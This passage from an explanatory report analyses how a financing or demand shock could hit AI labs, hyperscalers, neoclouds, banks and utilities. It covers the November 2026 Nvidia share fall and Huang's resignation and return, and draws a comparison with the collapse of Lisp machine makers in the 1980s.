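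Goldman expects the five companies to sell another $440 billion of bonds in 2027. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, expected the largest hyperscalers to invest $1.3 trillion that year. Without the bond money, they would have about $860 billion to invest, slightly more than they spent in 2026. This estimate is rough because it combines forecasts from two different firms, and Kress's company sells the chips. It suggests that if the hyperscalers could not sell bonds, their spending could stop growing without falling.

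Smaller builders would do worse. Goldman also expects about $300 billion of borrowing for individual projects in 2027, and many of those projects could not go ahead without it.

This shock would reduce new construction most. Labs would continue training models and serving customers with the chips already running. The missing data centres might not affect them for a year or more, because a campus that lost its loan in 2027 might not have opened until 2028 or 2029 anyway.

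### If customers spend less

Labs would lose revenue within weeks, because many of their customers pay by use. Labs would then stop renewing short-term compute rentals, which would hurt the neoclouds, and cloud companies would order fewer chips. Companies with thin margins and large fixed payments would run short of cash first.

The computing used to serve customers would shrink first, which could briefly leave more chips for research. Suppose a lab uses 30 of every 100 chips to serve customers and the other 70 for research. If usage falls by a third, 10 chips become free and researchers can use 80. But the lab still has to pay for all 100 with less money coming in. It would probably stop free services and cancel orders for future capacity, then cut research once its savings ran low.

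A fall in customer demand is the most dangerous of the three shocks because it would probably cause the other two. Investors and lenders put money into AI because they expect customers to pay for it later. It is less certain that the other two shocks would reduce demand, since a fall in share prices gives a programmer no direct reason to stop using Claude.

### Who could keep paying

The hyperscalers have the most money and good reasons to keep spending some of it on AI. Google needs good models to protect its search business, and all the hyperscalers want AI customers. Their shareholders tolerated negative cash flow while revenue was growing fast, but might not in a slump. If the hyperscalers kept paying while independent labs ran out of money, more of the leading research would end up inside a few very large companies.

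Nvidia could also support its customers with the money it now spends on buying back its own shares. It would have to provide some support, because it has promised to rent capacity that neoclouds can't sell. *Nvidia’s comeback bet* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's warning that it may have no use for "all the capacity we are committed to purchase". But Nvidia's own sales would fall in the same slump, so it would be a less dependable source of money than a company whose profits come from advertising.

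Governments' response is harder to predict. President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, and said the falling stock market had "probably" influenced him. That shows an interest in keeping the boom going, but it cost the government nothing. SB Energy, which is building the Ohio campus for OpenAI, says it has no agreement with any government body to fund the site's power plants. Governments might pay for defence or scientific computing, which would allow some research to continue, but replacing even a tenth of the five hyperscalers' capital spending would cost about $82 billion a year.

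Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, and many of the winning candidates had promised limits on data centres. Goldman's economists expect little change in federal law but think local bans could affect about 45% of planned US capacity.

Anthropic has the largest known reserve of the independent labs, at up to $213 billion including the proceeds of its share sale. If other labs failed first, it could hire their researchers and rent their chips cheaply. That would help less if Anthropic were losing customers too, because its computing contracts would use up the reserve.

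### Where the losses could spread

By October 2026, the US Federal Reserve had counted more than $680 billion of debt issued that year for advanced computing. Lichtenberg reports that such borrowing made up about 31% of all new investment-grade debt from nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. More than $1.1 trillion of public debt for advanced computing was outstanding.

Other totals differ because they cover different kinds of borrowing. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Fed counted public deals and some privately sold securities but left out other private placements. The true total is therefore probably higher than the Fed's figure.

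The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in building AI infrastructure. This figure is not an estimate of what the banks could lose. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) notes that it includes large technology firms, which could repay their debts even in a bad slump, as well as developers, private lenders and electricity companies. If borrowers accounting for a tenth of the exposure failed, and the banks recovered half of that money, they would lose about $50 billion. The Fed described the banking system as sound and resilient.

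Bond funds, life insurers and private lenders are more vulnerable because they hold the riskier debt. According to 樊, the Fed found that funds which lend to smaller companies were already limiting investors' withdrawals before the market fell in November. A fund with bad data-centre loans may also stop lending to businesses unrelated to AI, such as restaurant chains or machine-tool makers. Banks lend to some of these funds, so they could bear part of the losses.

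Losses could also spread through electricity companies. If a utility builds a power station for a data centre that never opens, it may try to recover the cost through household bills, or its shareholders may have to absorb it.

Large technology companies would also absorb some losses, though mostly on their own contracts. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) uses seven companies' filings to reconstruct the Fed's figure of $3 trillion in commitments outside reported debt. Guarantees for other companies came to $115 billion, or about 4% of the total. Nvidia's later guarantee for the Ohio campus raises that share to about 7%. Nearly all the rest is the companies' own future rent and orders, including $329 billion of Microsoft leases that have not started.

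In a slump, the seven companies would probably lose more on buildings and supplies they no longer needed than on other firms' debts. If they kept paying for them, their shareholders would bear the cost, and developers could still repay their loans. A crisis would be much more likely if one of the seven couldn't pay or forced its landlords to accept less.

The comparison with the telecom companies of 2000, which the Fed also makes, has become stronger now that the hyperscalers borrow so much instead of paying for most construction out of their profits, as they did before.

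### The market fall of November 2026

In November 2026, AI shares fell sharply while Nvidia's sales were still growing. This was a partial test of what happens when investors lose confidence but customers keep buying.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By mid-October | Three data-centre companies, including SB Energy, pause or drop plans to sell shares |
| 5 November | The Nasdaq 100 share index falls 6.4% after the midterm elections |
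| 12 November | Huang resigns from Nvidia |
| 17 November | Nvidia reports record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading after it raises $81.3 billion |
| 20 November | Nvidia's shares fall 14%, and the S&P 500 ends more than 10% below its recent high |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang, and its shares rise 31.5% |
| 24 November | Nvidia's shares fall about 8% during the day |

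Nvidia lost $2.6 trillion of market value in the seven weeks to 20 November, according to Dina's *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (2026). News of the accounting inquiry added to the fall that day. AFP's *Huang’s Return Fails to Ease Doubts as Nvidia Shares Slide* (2026) reported a drop that left the shares about a fifth below their 9 November level, even after the rebound.

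*'I can't wait to get back to work'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board voted unanimously to bring Huang back six days after ruling out his return. Kress remained finance chief, and independent directors are continuing the board's own inquiry.

Chip orders showed no visible effect. In the middle of the fall, Nvidia still forecast higher revenue for the next quarter. But customers order chips months ahead, so a forecast made on 17 November is weak evidence of what they decided that week. Elon Musk argued that some of Nvidia's supply deals depended on informal agreements with Huang and would end if he left. Huang was away for 11 days, which was too short to test this claim.

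Lending did tighten, but this began before Huang left. Mark (2026), in *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off*, dates the abandoned share sales to the first half of October. By 9 November, banks were setting stricter terms for AI construction, even when a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment, and neoclouds had shelved bond sales, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026). CoreWeave's bonds, already weak by then, fell further after Huang resigned, according to Mark (2026), in *Nvidia’s financing pullback puts the AI debt boom in the spotlight*.

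Strong borrowers paid only a little more to borrow. AI-related bonds sold in early November paid about 0.18 percentage points more interest than comparable existing bonds, up from an average of 0.08 since the start of 2025. On a $25 billion bond sale, roughly what Microsoft had just raised, that increase adds $25 million a year in interest, which would not lead a company of that size to cancel a data centre.

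Anthropic completed its record share sale despite the fall, which is good evidence that a strong lab can raise money in a bad market. The sale doesn't show that OpenAI could have done the same, since OpenAI was losing far more money and did not try to list its shares that month.

Weaker companies lost access to money first, as in the scenarios above, and the effects had not reached chip sales or the leading labs by the end of November. But the worst of the decline lasted about two weeks, and customers kept spending. James St. Aubin, an investment manager quoted in AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026), expected more selling because "Jensen's return doesn't answer the big questions investors were grappling with."

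### The Lisp machine makers

AI research has depended on expensive specialised hardware before. In the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers in the United States wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers. Engineers at MIT designed machines specially for it, and two companies that grew out of their laboratory, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold them from the early 1980s. Xerox and Texas Instruments sold Lisp machines too. A Lisp machine could cost around $100,000.

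Much of the demand came from businesses that wanted expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA, the US military's research agency, also paid for AI projects that used the machines.

The market for Lisp machines collapsed in the late 1980s. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun had become fast enough to run Lisp well, and they cost much less. Many businesses also found expert systems expensive to keep up to date, and DARPA cut its support for some AI work. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987. Symbolics lasted longer but filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

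Programmers kept using Lisp after Lisp machines fell out of use, and they agreed on a formal US standard for the language in 1994. Useful expert systems moved to ordinary computers. Research on neural networks, the ancestors of today's models, had never depended on Lisp machines and made important progress in the same years. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks. By 1989, researchers at Bell Labs were using it to train networks to read handwritten postcodes.

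Lisp machines did disappear, and programmers who had used them missed their unusually well-integrated software for years. AI also got a bad reputation with funders, which hurt researchers whose work had nothing to do with expert systems.

The precedent suggests that ideas would survive a fall in chip purchases, but it is a poor guide to how fast research would continue. Lisp machines failed largely because something cheaper did the same job, so a researcher who lost one could carry on with a workstation. A lab that lost 100,000 GPUs for lack of money would have nothing comparable to move to. Current methods also depend much more on computing power than most AI research did in the 1980s.

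Today's companies also have far more customers. Lisp machines served a small professional market, while ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. A closer parallel to Lisp machines would be Nvidia losing its customers to a cheaper kind of chip, which would badly hurt its shareholders but probably help AI research.

### What a downturn would destroy, and what it would leave

A trained model is a file of numbers that costs very little to store. If a lab went bankrupt, its creditors would own the file and would have good reason to sell it or keep charging people to use it. Customers might lose access for a while, but the model would be no less capable. Open-weight models are even less likely to be lost, since many people already have copies on their computers.

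People could lose access to AI without the technology getting worse. A company in trouble might end its free service or stop selling answers below cost. Someone who relied on free access and couldn't pay would then be unable to do things they could do before. Falling chip rents would reduce this risk by making models cheaper to run.

Published methods would remain available after any bankruptcy, but unpublished ones depend more on the people who know them. Researchers who lost their jobs could take much of what they knew to other employers, although Amodei has argued that the skill of building complicated systems belongs to whole teams. If a lab lost half its staff, neither those who left nor those who stayed might be able to repeat its last training run without a lot of relearning. Notes on failed experiments could also disappear, and other labs would then waste computing time repeating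 the experiments.

Finished data centres and their power connections would remain useful to new owners. Half-built ones would be worth much less, because a buyer would have to pay to finish them and may want a different design. Many planned sites would leave only land and a place in the queue for electricity.

Anyone who still had money would benefit first from cheaper used chips. Suppose a slump cut the price of a used H100, including its share of the server and network, from $40,000 to $10,000. A university with $10 million could then buy 1,000 instead of 250. Power and space would cost another $3.5 million a year, so cheap chips would help well-funded universities more than poor ones.

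Suppliers could take longer to recover. If memory makers cancelled new factories during a slump, the next boom would begin with a memory shortage that more spending couldn't fix for years. AI progress would then stay slower long after investors had returned.

For most users, the main loss would be that improvements arrived later or not at all. A hospital that used a model to summarise patients' records could keep doing so if its supplier cancelled the next model. A company that had planned its business around AI agents that can work alone for a month might have to wait years for them.

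A downturn could delay new dangerous abilities, but it would not remove those that existing models already have. Labs short of money might also cut the teams that test models and look for misuse, because that work brings in little revenue, even though the models would still be in use.
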